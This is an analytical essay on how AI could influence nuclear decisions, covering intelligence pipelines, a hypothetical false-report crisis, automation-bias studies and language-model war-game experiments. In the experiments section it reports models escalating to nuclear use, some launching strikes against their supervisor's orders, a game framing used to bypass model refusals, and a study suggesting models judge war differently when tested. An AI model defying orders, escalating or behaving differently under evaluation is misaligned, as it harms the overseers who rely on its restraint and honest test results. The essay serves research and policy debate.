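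The study is more informative than a survey of the public alone because it includes serving politicians. But answering questions about a war is very different from deciding whether to fight one, and most members of parliament would not take part in that decision. The respondents also read a scenario in which the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to work out whether it did. Russia could prove it only by revealing how the system worked, which would help NATO to disable it. NATO might also suspect that Russia's leaders had kept an off switch. An off switch would leave the threat little more credible than an ordinary one, but without it they would be risking their own country on software they could no longer stop.

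The trigger is another difficulty. Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion fairly reliably, which is all that a system for retaliation needs. A computer enforcing the threat in the survey would have to recognise when Britain had come to Estonia's aid. Its programmers would have to decide beforehand whether sending ammunition, sharing satellite images, or flying a patrol near the border counted as aid. Britain could help Estonia without setting off the system if their definition were too narrow, and if it were too broad, a single misidentified aircraft could start a nuclear war that neither government had chosen.

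## How AI in conventional systems can affect a nuclear decision

Even if the United States kept machine learning out of every warning system and launch procedure, AI could still influence a president's decision from outside. An indirect pathway is a route by which AI output from outside nuclear command shapes a nuclear decision. Shanahan, who set up Project Maven and was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has argued that these pathways need as much study as AI inside nuclear command. The argument rests on three premises:

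1. Leaders who decide about nuclear weapons rely partly on conventional intelligence.
2. AI increasingly shapes that intelligence.
3. Leaders may not know where AI played a part.

If all three are true, a ban on AI inside NC3 would not keep AI out of the decision.

### Do nuclear decisions draw on conventional intelligence?

Situation monitoring, one of the five functions of nuclear command, depends almost by definition on conventional sensors, because no country could follow world events with sensors built only for nuclear warning. The U.S. Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, but Shanahan writes that even the most complete descriptions of NC3 leave out a "staggering number" of conventional networks and sensors that feed into it or could.

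This intelligence would matter most in a conventional war that might turn nuclear and least in a surprise missile attack, although even then officers would interpret an ambiguous warning in light of what they already believed about the adversary. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former senior US arms control official, thinks the risks from AI are potentially much greater where conventional war and nuclear deterrence overlap than inside nuclear command itself.

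### How far does AI shape that intelligence?

The war with Iran showed that US forces already use AI to analyse intelligence. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) reported that by May 2025 people were using the part of Maven run by NGA, the satellite imagery agency, through more than 35 service and command tools. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* explains that partners can bring its detections into software they already have, so an analyst can rely on a machine detection without opening Maven. The agency also uses AI to direct analysts towards unusual activity. Even a report that a person wrote from scratch may therefore depend on which images a program selected for that person to see.

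The most direct evidence about nuclear planners comes from Admiral Correll of STRATCOM, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help analyse and interpret large streams of data. Kimball (2026) quotes this statement in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* as a sign of how quickly AI is entering nuclear operations. But STRATCOM also has conventional duties, and the quoted sentence doesn't identify the data. AI use is clearly growing, but nobody has published an estimate of how much of the intelligence that reaches nuclear planners contains AI output.

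### Would leaders know?

In some cases, decision-makers would know that intelligence was machine-generated. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) puts a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), on products made without human involvement. According to Freedberg (2025), Vice Admiral Whitworth, then the agency's director, thought it important that commanders, the defense secretary and the president have this information.

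The label has gaps, however. It probably wouldn't appear on a report in which an analyst had accepted a machine's detection, because a person had then handled the product. When somebody copies a fact from a labeled image into a briefing, the label isn't automatically copied too. According to Breaking Defense, Whitworth also suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to label such products routinely. Shanahan worries more about language models. Staff might use one for an assessment unrelated to nuclear weapons, and parts of it could later enter nuclear planning "without explicit attribution". Leaders may therefore not know when a person and a program produced something together, even though they will often know when a product is fully automated.

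### Hasn't intelligence always been unreliable?

The three premises show that AI is likely to have some part in a nuclear decision, but not that it would make the decision worse. In the 1950s many American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers, and then in missiles. AI Frontiers argues that these errors contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion were also wrong. All of these mistakes happened without AI, and presidents have always read reports that several layers of staff had shortened.

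Shanahan accepts part of this reply, agreeing that some effects of AI might not differ much from what happened before it, and that officials who dismiss a machine's output in favour of gut instinct could do just as much harm. Ford goes further and argues that the value of AI support depends on the alternative. A president facing a missile warning has a few minutes and a short menu of prepared options. An AI tool might be much better than having only those, even if it would be worse than a large team of advisers with several days to work.

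Intelligence was unreliable before AI too, but AI may make shared mistakes harder to notice. During the missile-gap debate, the Army and Navy believed that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than the Air Force estimated, and anyone who read the estimates could see the disagreement. If several agencies use the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and readers would no longer see a disagreement that could warn them of it. Commanders also learn over the years which analysts tend to exaggerate, but they have less chance to learn this about software that changes every few months.

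### A false report in an invented crisis

In a hypothetical conventional war at sea between the United States and China, a satellite photographs twelve long vehicles under tarpaulins on a road near a Chinese base that houses a nuclear missile brigade. The vehicles are lorries carrying fuel and bridging equipment, but an image detector flags them as mobile missile launchers. Its developers trained it mostly on peacetime images, in which such convoys rarely appear. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decision-making.

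The image analyst is the first person who could catch the error, by measuring the vehicles against known launchers or asking for another picture. But the analyst has hundreds of flags to review and accepts this one after a minute. The database now lists twelve confirmed launchers without the detector's score, so everyone who opens the entry will see a wrong detection presented as fact. The database's managers could have prevented this by requiring every entry to keep its score and a link to the image.

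The next morning an officer at the regional headquarters asks a language model to summarise 40 overnight reports on China's missile forces. In one of them, a specialist on the brigade has written that the vehicles might be launchers but that the usual guards and command vehicles are missing. The model omits this caveat and writes that China has dispersed twelve nuclear-capable launchers. The officer could catch the omission by opening the original report, and the specialist would spot it immediately if anyone sent over the summary, but the summary goes to STRATCOM without either check. An intelligence officer there could ask how many independent sources support the claim and whether anyone has seen a missile. If nobody asks, the last people who could catch the error are the general who briefs the president and the president.

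The president would almost certainly not launch nuclear weapons in response to this report, but might well order bombers to disperse. Chinese leaders would see the bombers move and might send their real launchers out of the base for safety. The next satellite image would show them on the road, which would seem to confirm the false report.

The strike on the school in Minab shows that a wrong label can pass through several organisations. The Defense Intelligence Agency labelled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command, according to a *New York Times* report that Gizmodo summarised. Some staff at Central Command had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US media reports from September. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying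 data or for finding flaws in it. If these accounts are right, people made the original mistake, and some of those who might have caught it thought the software was checking for such errors.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest estimating such risks with an event tree, a method that engineers use for nuclear power stations. It starts with an error, such as false threat data, and multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails to stop it. In the invented crisis, the analyst might miss the error 20% of the time, the summary might omit the specialist's doubts 30% of the time, and STRATCOM's staff might pass the claim on unchecked 50% of the time. The error would then reach the briefing in 3% of cases. If the rush of war raised these figures to 50%, 50% and 80%, the error would get through in 20% of cases, almost seven times as often, although no single failure rate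 had risen more than 2.5 times. These numbers are invented, and Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method has trouble with human and organisational failures, which make up much of this example.

### When two sources share an error

People usually check a doubtful report against a second source. This helps less if both sources can make the same mistake.

Suppose two sensors each give a false alarm once in 1,000 trials. If they fail independently, both will give a false alarm in the same trial once in a million trials (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Now suppose 5% of the first sensor's false alarms come from a software error that also triggers the second. When the first gives a false alarm, there is a 5% chance that the shared error has also triggered the second, and otherwise about a 0.1% chance that the second gives one by coincidence. Both sensors will then give a false alarm together about 51 times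 in a million trials, or roughly once in 20,000.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that also trigger the second | False agreements per million trials |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |

Each sensor in the bottom row is individually as accurate as before, so testing one sensor at a time would not reveal the problem. Adding a third sensor with the same software error would barely help. Three independent sensors would falsely agree once in a billion trials, but these three would still do so about 50 times in a million. Halving all the other errors would make almost no difference, because nearly all the false agreements come from the shared error.

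In the invented crisis, an officer might check images from a second satellite to confirm the first. If the same detector processes both sets, it will probably mistake the lorries for launchers again. Shared training data can also cause repeated errors. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) warns that an algorithm trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might treat a conventional strike as the start of a nuclear one. Two warning programs trained on the same simulations could both do this, and an enemy who tampered with the shared data could corrupt both at once.

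### Faster strikes and less time to judge them

The pathways in the hypothetical crisis distort what American leaders believe. AI can also affect the opposing leaders' nuclear decisions, even when the American software makes no mistakes, because they must judge the purpose of a fast conventional campaign.

Ford cites a report that an operator using Maven can approve as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. If Chinese staff needed six hours to establish whether attacks on their command posts were part of an attempt to disable their nuclear forces, one operator could approve 180 targets in that time without Maven and 480 with it. If 5% of those targets also served nuclear forces, the number of alarming strikes would rise from 9 to 24 before China's leaders had an answer. These strike figures assume that every approved target is hit within the six hours, but Ford notes that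 flight times and stocks of weapons also limit the number of strikes.

Having less time also changes which ideas leaders consider. They tend to fix on the first proposals they hear, according to AI Frontiers. Many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the first few days, before the president's advisers had time to reject them. Chinese leaders who were losing command posts by the hour might not have time to think of better ideas. They might also fear losing their nuclear weapons if they didn't use them soon.

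American commanders might raise the risk of nuclear war without noticing. Ford describes them as playing two games at once, one to win the conventional war and the other to keep it from turning nuclear. A command post may be an excellent target in the first game but a terrible one in the second. Military staff normally check plans for this kind of problem, but the Arms Control Association warns that planning software with poor code or incomplete data could give it too little weight. Ford doubts that anyone knows how to train software for both games, because the second depends so much on the fears and politics of particular leaders. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) adds that AI may overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis.

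This pathway depends on commanders' choices. They could pause after the first wave or leave targets near nuclear forces until last, and faster planning would make it easier to revise the target list. But pausing would give up some of the advantage the software was supposed to provide. The war with Iran is little evidence either way, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to fear losing.

### Tracking mobile launchers and submarines

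A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack has less reason to fire first. China and Russia protect part of their nuclear forces by moving missiles around on trucks, and the United States relies heavily on submarines that hide in the open ocean. Shanahan argues that if AI could find and continuously track these forces, their owners might doubt that they could retaliate, which would make them more tempted to strike first in a crisis.

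Land-based launchers will probably become vulnerable before submarines do. An attacker could combine drones, radar, satellite images and intercepted signals, and use AI to learn a brigade's routines. A single sighting isn't enough, because a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be 30 kilometres away by the time a missile with a half-hour flight arrives. The attacker would then have to search about 2,800 square kilometres, though roads and terrain would narrow the area. To avoid this, the attacker has to keep watching the launcher or find it again before the missile arrives. US forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991, even though they controlled the air.

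As Ford points out, finding a launcher is also only one part of destroying it. If a country had 100 mobile launchers and an attacker had a 90% chance of finding each one, a 90% chance of tracking it until a weapon arrived, and a 90% chance of then destroying it, about 27 launchers would survive on average. If the chance of success at each step were 99%, about three would survive. Even three nuclear missiles would deter most attackers, but the country's leaders might not feel safe with three, especially if they expected missile defences to stop some.

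Submarines are harder to find. In November 2024 the Arms Control Association judged that the necessary sensors, such as lasers and instruments that detect small magnetic disturbances, were still immature. It is also unclear which countries would gain from better sensors. The United States, Britain and France rely on hiding their missile submarines in the deep ocean. Russia and China keep theirs in smaller "bastions" near their own coasts, protected by ships and aircraft. Ford notes that a searcher would have much less water to cover there. Britain may have the most to lose, because submarines carry all its nuclear weapons and it normally has only one on patrol.

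As with China's mobile missiles, the fear of being tracked could do damage long before tracking works this well. World Economic Forum (2018), an article on research at the US policy institute RAND, described the danger of a government believing that a rival could see everything. Such a government might put more warheads on missiles that it could launch on warning, or build more missiles. A successful demonstration against conventional launchers in a regional war might be enough to cause this fear. The search could also cause alarm. If US reconnaissance drones flew deep into China to look for launchers, Chinese officers might mistake them for armed drones, and if one crashed into a launcher by accident, they might think it was the first shot of an attack.

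### How AI could reduce error

Better software could have stopped the false report in the invented crisis at several points. The database could have kept the detector's score with the entry and warned readers that every later mention of the launchers came from a single image. The officer could have asked the language model to list every doubt and contradiction in the 40 reports before summarising them. A second detector, trained by another team on different images, would have been less likely to mistake the same lorries for launchers. In the sensor example, reducing the shared errors from 5% to 1% of the first sensor's false alarms cuts false agreements by almost four-fifths.

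AI is also well suited to comparing old and new images. Commercial satellite photographs of the Minab site from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网. A program that compared them with the older images behind the target file could have prompted a person to look again. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up this type of error. Lewis said armed forces don't get features that would help prevent it because they rarely ask for them.

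AI could help people identify a faulty sensor in a nuclear warning system, as the previous section described. Reliable tracking could also sometimes calm a crisis. In the invented crisis, continuous surveillance of the Chinese base would have shown that the real launchers were still inside. Chinese leaders would have good reason to dislike that surveillance, because the United States could use the same pictures to target the launchers.

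## What experiments show about people and language models in crises

In the invented crisis above, the 20% chance that the analyst accepts a wrong detection was a guess. Experiments could replace some guesses like this with measurements. Tests on people measure how often someone accepts a bad recommendation, while tests on language models measure what a model recommends or does. An alarming result in one kind of test doesn't imply an alarming result in the other. A model might give reckless advice that a careful officer rejects, or it might usually be sensible but make a small error that a careless officer accepts.

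### How people use a machine's advice

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant saw an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and judged from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

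People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most experienced. However, only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's questions about AI correctly, so we can't learn much about real experts from the results.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

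| Measure | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (estimate for easier rounds) | 8% | 18% |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice from the AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and exposure to AI may explain this. But the public's practice score was about what guessing between two answers would produce, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. None of these factors individually predicted mistakes, so knowing more about AI doesn't seem to explain the cadets' advantage. The cadets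 may have tried harder, or West Point may admit unusually careful people. The public also took the test three years earlier.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser was well tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, but the "well-tested" adviser in the experiment was no more likely to be right than the other one. Relying on an official description of a tool would help the cadets if the description reflected real tests, but it could mislead them if the tool had only passed a security review.

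The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This probably exaggerates how much they distrusted the AI, because the calculation seems to include many trials in which a cadet's first answer was already right and needed no change. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice of any kind, about 524 (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9).

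The experiment may understate how often people would follow wrong advice from a real system, because its AI was wrong about half the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with tools that were always highly accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. An officer whose software has been right 200 times in a row has more reason to stop checking it. The experiment also couldn't measure what happens when the software fails to raise an alert, because participants always made their own judgement first.

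There is less research on more senior people. Paul Lushenko has studied the attitudes of cadets and others in the US military, partly through an experiment in which people judge hypothetical AI systems with randomly varied features. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but have conservative views about how to use and oversee it. Wood and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Lushenko on how AI affects strategic-level decisions in the US military. Studies of attitudes can show what officers want from a system, but not whether an officer who believes that people should check every output would do so at three in the morning.

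### The first war games with language models

In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made military and foreign-policy decisions for invented countries in simulations that included invasions and cyberattacks. According to Fujimoto and Benz, peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but every model escalated at first, and most took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

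In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts and language models play the same game about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices. All the models in these studies are now obsolete, but the comparison with experts is still valuable because most later studies don't have one. Without it, we can't tell whether a model that escalates in half its games is more dangerous than the people it would advise.

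### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The most publicised experiment came from King's College London in February 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

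On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Each could choose from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. All-out conventional war scored 100 and a limited nuclear strike 450. The models were given descriptions of the actions but not the scores. The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them more extreme, and only the side that had the accident was told it was one.

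The table shows the share of its 14 appearances in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | 450 or higher (nuclear use) | 850 or higher (threat to destroy cities) | 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times by accident |

At least one side reached 450 in 95% of the games, but choices at 450 or higher made up only about 4% to 11% of the roughly 650 choices the two players made across all games. Payne counts 28 such choices that were followed by another turn, and the final turns of the 21 games could have added at most 42 more. Some of these choices were threats rather than strikes, because the actions scored at 850 and 950 are threats. AI Frontiers reported that models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which makes it sound as if nearly every decision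 was a nuclear strike.

The rules also favoured escalation. A country could win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, and the game treated the result as mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn. This removes much of what deters real leaders, who expect retaliation. Players never chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but it is less surprising in a game where players can win only by gaining territory and get nothing for giving it up.

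The rules don't explain everything, however, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against other models and reached 450 in 17% of its appearances. With one, it won six of eight games and reached 450 in all of them. In a 20-turn game about the survival of a government, it mostly acted with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini assessed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes on military targets, which it described as "controlled", and an accident turned them into all-out war.

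The deadline may not have been the only cause. Games with deadlines used different scenarios from games without them, and Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. In one scenario with a deadline, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war in that scenario, on turn 4. If it chose war because it accepted that premise, it was partly following instructions.

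### One model, three experiments

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested language models on a single decision. The model advises Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. Launching guarantees victory, Beta can't retaliate, and the prompt doesn't mention civilians. Each of nine models answered 30 times in every combination of language and situation.

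In one situation Alpha was going to win anyway, so a launch would gain nothing. GPT-5.2 launched every time in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Sonnet's rate fell to zero when the prompt was in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53% to 13% in Japanese but rose to 100% in French and Portuguese, so changing the language doesn't reliably reduce launches.

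In a further test, Touchent kept the English prompt but added a one-sentence instruction to do all the analysis in English, and Sonnet's launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. With an instruction to analyse in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. A staff officer might add such an instruction just to make the reasoning easier to read. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, particularly Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore describe what models do after the framing has bypassed a safeguard.

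In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models with individual questions instead of a contest. The benchmark comes from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also supplies the Pentagon. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. For each scenario, the models recommended one of several listed actions for a real country, such as India or France. The researchers varied the country and the wording, shuffled the order of the options, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

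In the crisis scenarios, all eight models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers, but they recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was also tested in Payne's and Touchent's experiments, so comparing its results across the three shows how much they depend on the experiment's design.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's role | What the rules reward | Result |
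|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader | Gaining territory | 450 or higher in 17% of appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leader | Holding more territory when time runs out | 450 or higher in every game |
| Touchent, in English | Adviser | Launching, which wins at no cost | Launch in 100% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser | Nothing, as nobody keeps score | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

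These percentages measure different things, since a game gives a model many chances to escalate and a question gives it one. Even so, they differ too much for any one of them to represent the model's general tendency to use nuclear weapons. Each describes its behavior under one set of rules. The same model could be the subject of a headline about "bloodthirsty" AI based on Touchent's game and a reassuring one based on the benchmark.

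The country being advised also had a large effect in the benchmark. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Countries have different nuclear policies, so this gap isn't necessarily bias. In a check of their reasoning, the models often cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The rate rose by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four for GPT-5.2 and GLM when added sentences described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a large nuclear strike. The other five models showed no significant change.

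Multiple-choice questions can make a model's advice look more extreme or more decisive than it would be in ordinary use. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of answers to questions about crises and 39% of answers to the other questions. They often suggested combining options or attaching conditions, as a human adviser might.

### What carries over to decision support

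Payne's games are weak evidence about a launch decision, because no government has proposed letting a language model make one. AI Frontiers makes this objection, and Payne agrees that nobody proposes it. The games are more relevant to software that predicts how an adversary will react, which officials have discussed as a possible aid to leaders. Between 51% and 66% of the models' predictions came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move. That margin is wide, since a model that predicted a formal protest (3 points) would count as right if the opponent sent troops across the border (50 points). In 6% to 11% of cases, depending on the model, the prediction was at least 200 points too low. The models were also predicting the moves of other language models, which may be easier or harder to predict than people.

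The benchmark is closer to decision support because its models advise, and its most useful result is that their advice was inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same crisis question all agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five and three staff officers each ask it the same question, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation. An officer who did would have no way of knowing that the answer was unusual. Software could ask the question 20 times and display the spread of answers. This would expose inconsistency but not bad judgement, since Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

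Replacing one model with another can also change the advice. In the crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers. In 90 simulated conflicts reported in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a conflict went on. They were acting as commanders, without the lawyers and no-strike lists that US forces use, so the numbers don't predict civilian deaths from the Maven Smart System. The differences between models are still another reason for a unit to repeat its tests when it switches models.

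*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that a model's judgements about war depend on whether it is being tested, so results may not carry over to ordinary use. The Pentagon's versions of the models also have different instructions, documents and restrictions from the public ones. More capable models have since replaced those in all of these studies, and they might be steadier or might simply argue more persuasively for a bad option.

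The experiments on people are more directly relevant, because US policy relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes. They show that people sometimes abandon a correct judgement because a machine advises otherwise, even when they could have checked the answer themselves. They don't establish how often this would happen in nuclear command, because a cadet identifying an aircraft has seconds, works alone and risks nothing, whereas a general assessing a warning has long experience, colleagues to consult and far more to lose. Experience and colleagues should help, but fear and exhaustion could cancel out some of the benefit. Multiplying the cadets' 8% by a language model's error rate wouldn't give a valid estimate of the danger either, because judging the shape of a wing is very different from judging a summary of 40 reports.

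### A better experiment

None of these experiments gave experienced officers a language model's advice during a simulated nuclear crisis and measured its effect. Such an experiment could use the false report from the previous section. Officers would receive the 40 reports on China's missile forces in one of three forms: the originals, a summary by a human analyst, or a summary by a model. Both summaries would leave out the specialist's doubt about the launchers. The researchers would record whether officers opened the original report, how likely they thought a nuclear attack was before and after reading, and what they recommended to the president. The human summary is an essential comparison because staff officers also leave things out.

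The planted error should be rare. If every summary contained one, officers would soon learn to look for it, so most summaries should be accurate to give them a reason to trust the tool. The officers should work in teams, as they would at STRATCOM, with some sessions late at night. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system that people will use, including its instructions and documents. The experiment would need to be repeated whenever a new model changed the summaries.

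Finding enough participants would be the main difficulty. Researchers would need about 200 officers in each of the three groups, or 600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 10% in the share who miss the error. Few serving generals could spare the time, but mid-career officers at the war colleges and retired members of nuclear staffs could take part.

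## What governments have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which lists no statement from Israel or North Korea. The seven use similar phrases, but some promise only that a person will decide whether to use a weapon. Others also cover the actions that carry out the decision, or the information behind it. The officer in the invented crisis who forwarded a misleading AI summary may therefore not have broken any government's promise.

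### The exact words

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). This 1968 treaty recognises five nuclear weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. The three governments promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Read literally, "informing" includes the missile warnings and intelligence that leaders see before they decide. Shanahan points out that the paper doesn't mention AI, so the promise should hold whatever technology a government uses.

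The word "critical" is a weakness because it leaves each government to decide which actions count. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that states had not yet clearly defined which actions must remain under human oversight.

The United States has restated the promise twice. In October 2022 the Biden administration said it would keep a human in the loop for the same critical actions, and for decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as to start. In May 2026 the Trump administration told NPT members that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions". The new wording no longer limits the promise to critical actions, so officials can't exempt an action by calling it minor. But it also drops "all actions", so a single person somewhere in the process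 might satisfy it, whereas the 2022 wording required a person for each critical action. It is unclear whether either change was intentional.

Congress used narrower language in Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act, which makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". This principle applies after the president has decided. For example, missile crews must still act to launch, regardless of what persuaded the president to give the order.

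In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers less than the 2022 paper, but it includes China. Two months earlier, China had not endorsed the non-binding "Blueprint for Action" from a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, known as REAIM (GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024)). The Blueprint repeated the 2022 phrase about informing and executing decisions, and the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it. China may have objected to another part of the document, but its choices suggest that Chinese leaders found it easier to make a promise about the decision than about the information behind it.

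A Chinese white paper of November 2025 said that humans should take "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control. The second phrase could include nuclear missiles, but it doesn't cover intelligence summaries, which aren't weapons systems.

In its 2026 report to NPT members, Russia said that human involvement and judgement have "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation), with strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. This wording still allows machines to do a great deal. Even Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, would arguably fit it if former officers' accounts are right, because leaders would switch the system on and officers would send the launch orders.

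India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". That wording could cover putting weapons on alert as well as firing them. Pakistan has said it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use and wants all nuclear weapon states to endorse the principle.

| Commitment | Decision to use | Carrying it out | Information behind it |
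|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Implied | Yes, for critical actions | Yes, for critical actions |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Implied | Yes, for critical actions | Yes, for critical actions |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Assumes that the president decides | Yes | No |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Implied | Yes, for weapons systems | No |
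| Indian statement, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | No |
| US national report, 2026 | Implied | Yes | Yes |
| Russian national report, 2026 | Probably | Probably | Unclear |

France referred back to the 2022 commitment in its 2026 report, so it belongs in the first row. Pakistan's own statement covers only the decision, but the Blueprint it endorsed covers more. Britain also promised in its 2022 defence AI strategy to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any AI in its strategic systems. That promise rules out replacing the prime minister with software but barely covers software that advises the prime minister.

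### An AI-written assessment reaches the president

Suppose the president receives the false report from the invented crisis as a one-page assessment written by a language model. It states that China has dispersed twelve nuclear-capable launchers and leaves out the specialist's doubts. Suppose also that the war is going much worse than in the earlier version, and the president relies on this page when ordering a limited nuclear strike.

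The United States would have kept the promise Biden made with Xi, because a person made the decision. It would have complied with Section 1638 as long as people carried out the order. India's and Russia's wording would probably permit the same in their own systems.

Only the promises about "informing" a decision might apply to the assessment, and whether they did would depend partly on when someone asked. The officer who requested the summary worked at a regional headquarters and wanted to follow a conventional war. Nobody could have known that morning that the summary would become critical to a nuclear decision, so nobody would have treated it as needing special control.

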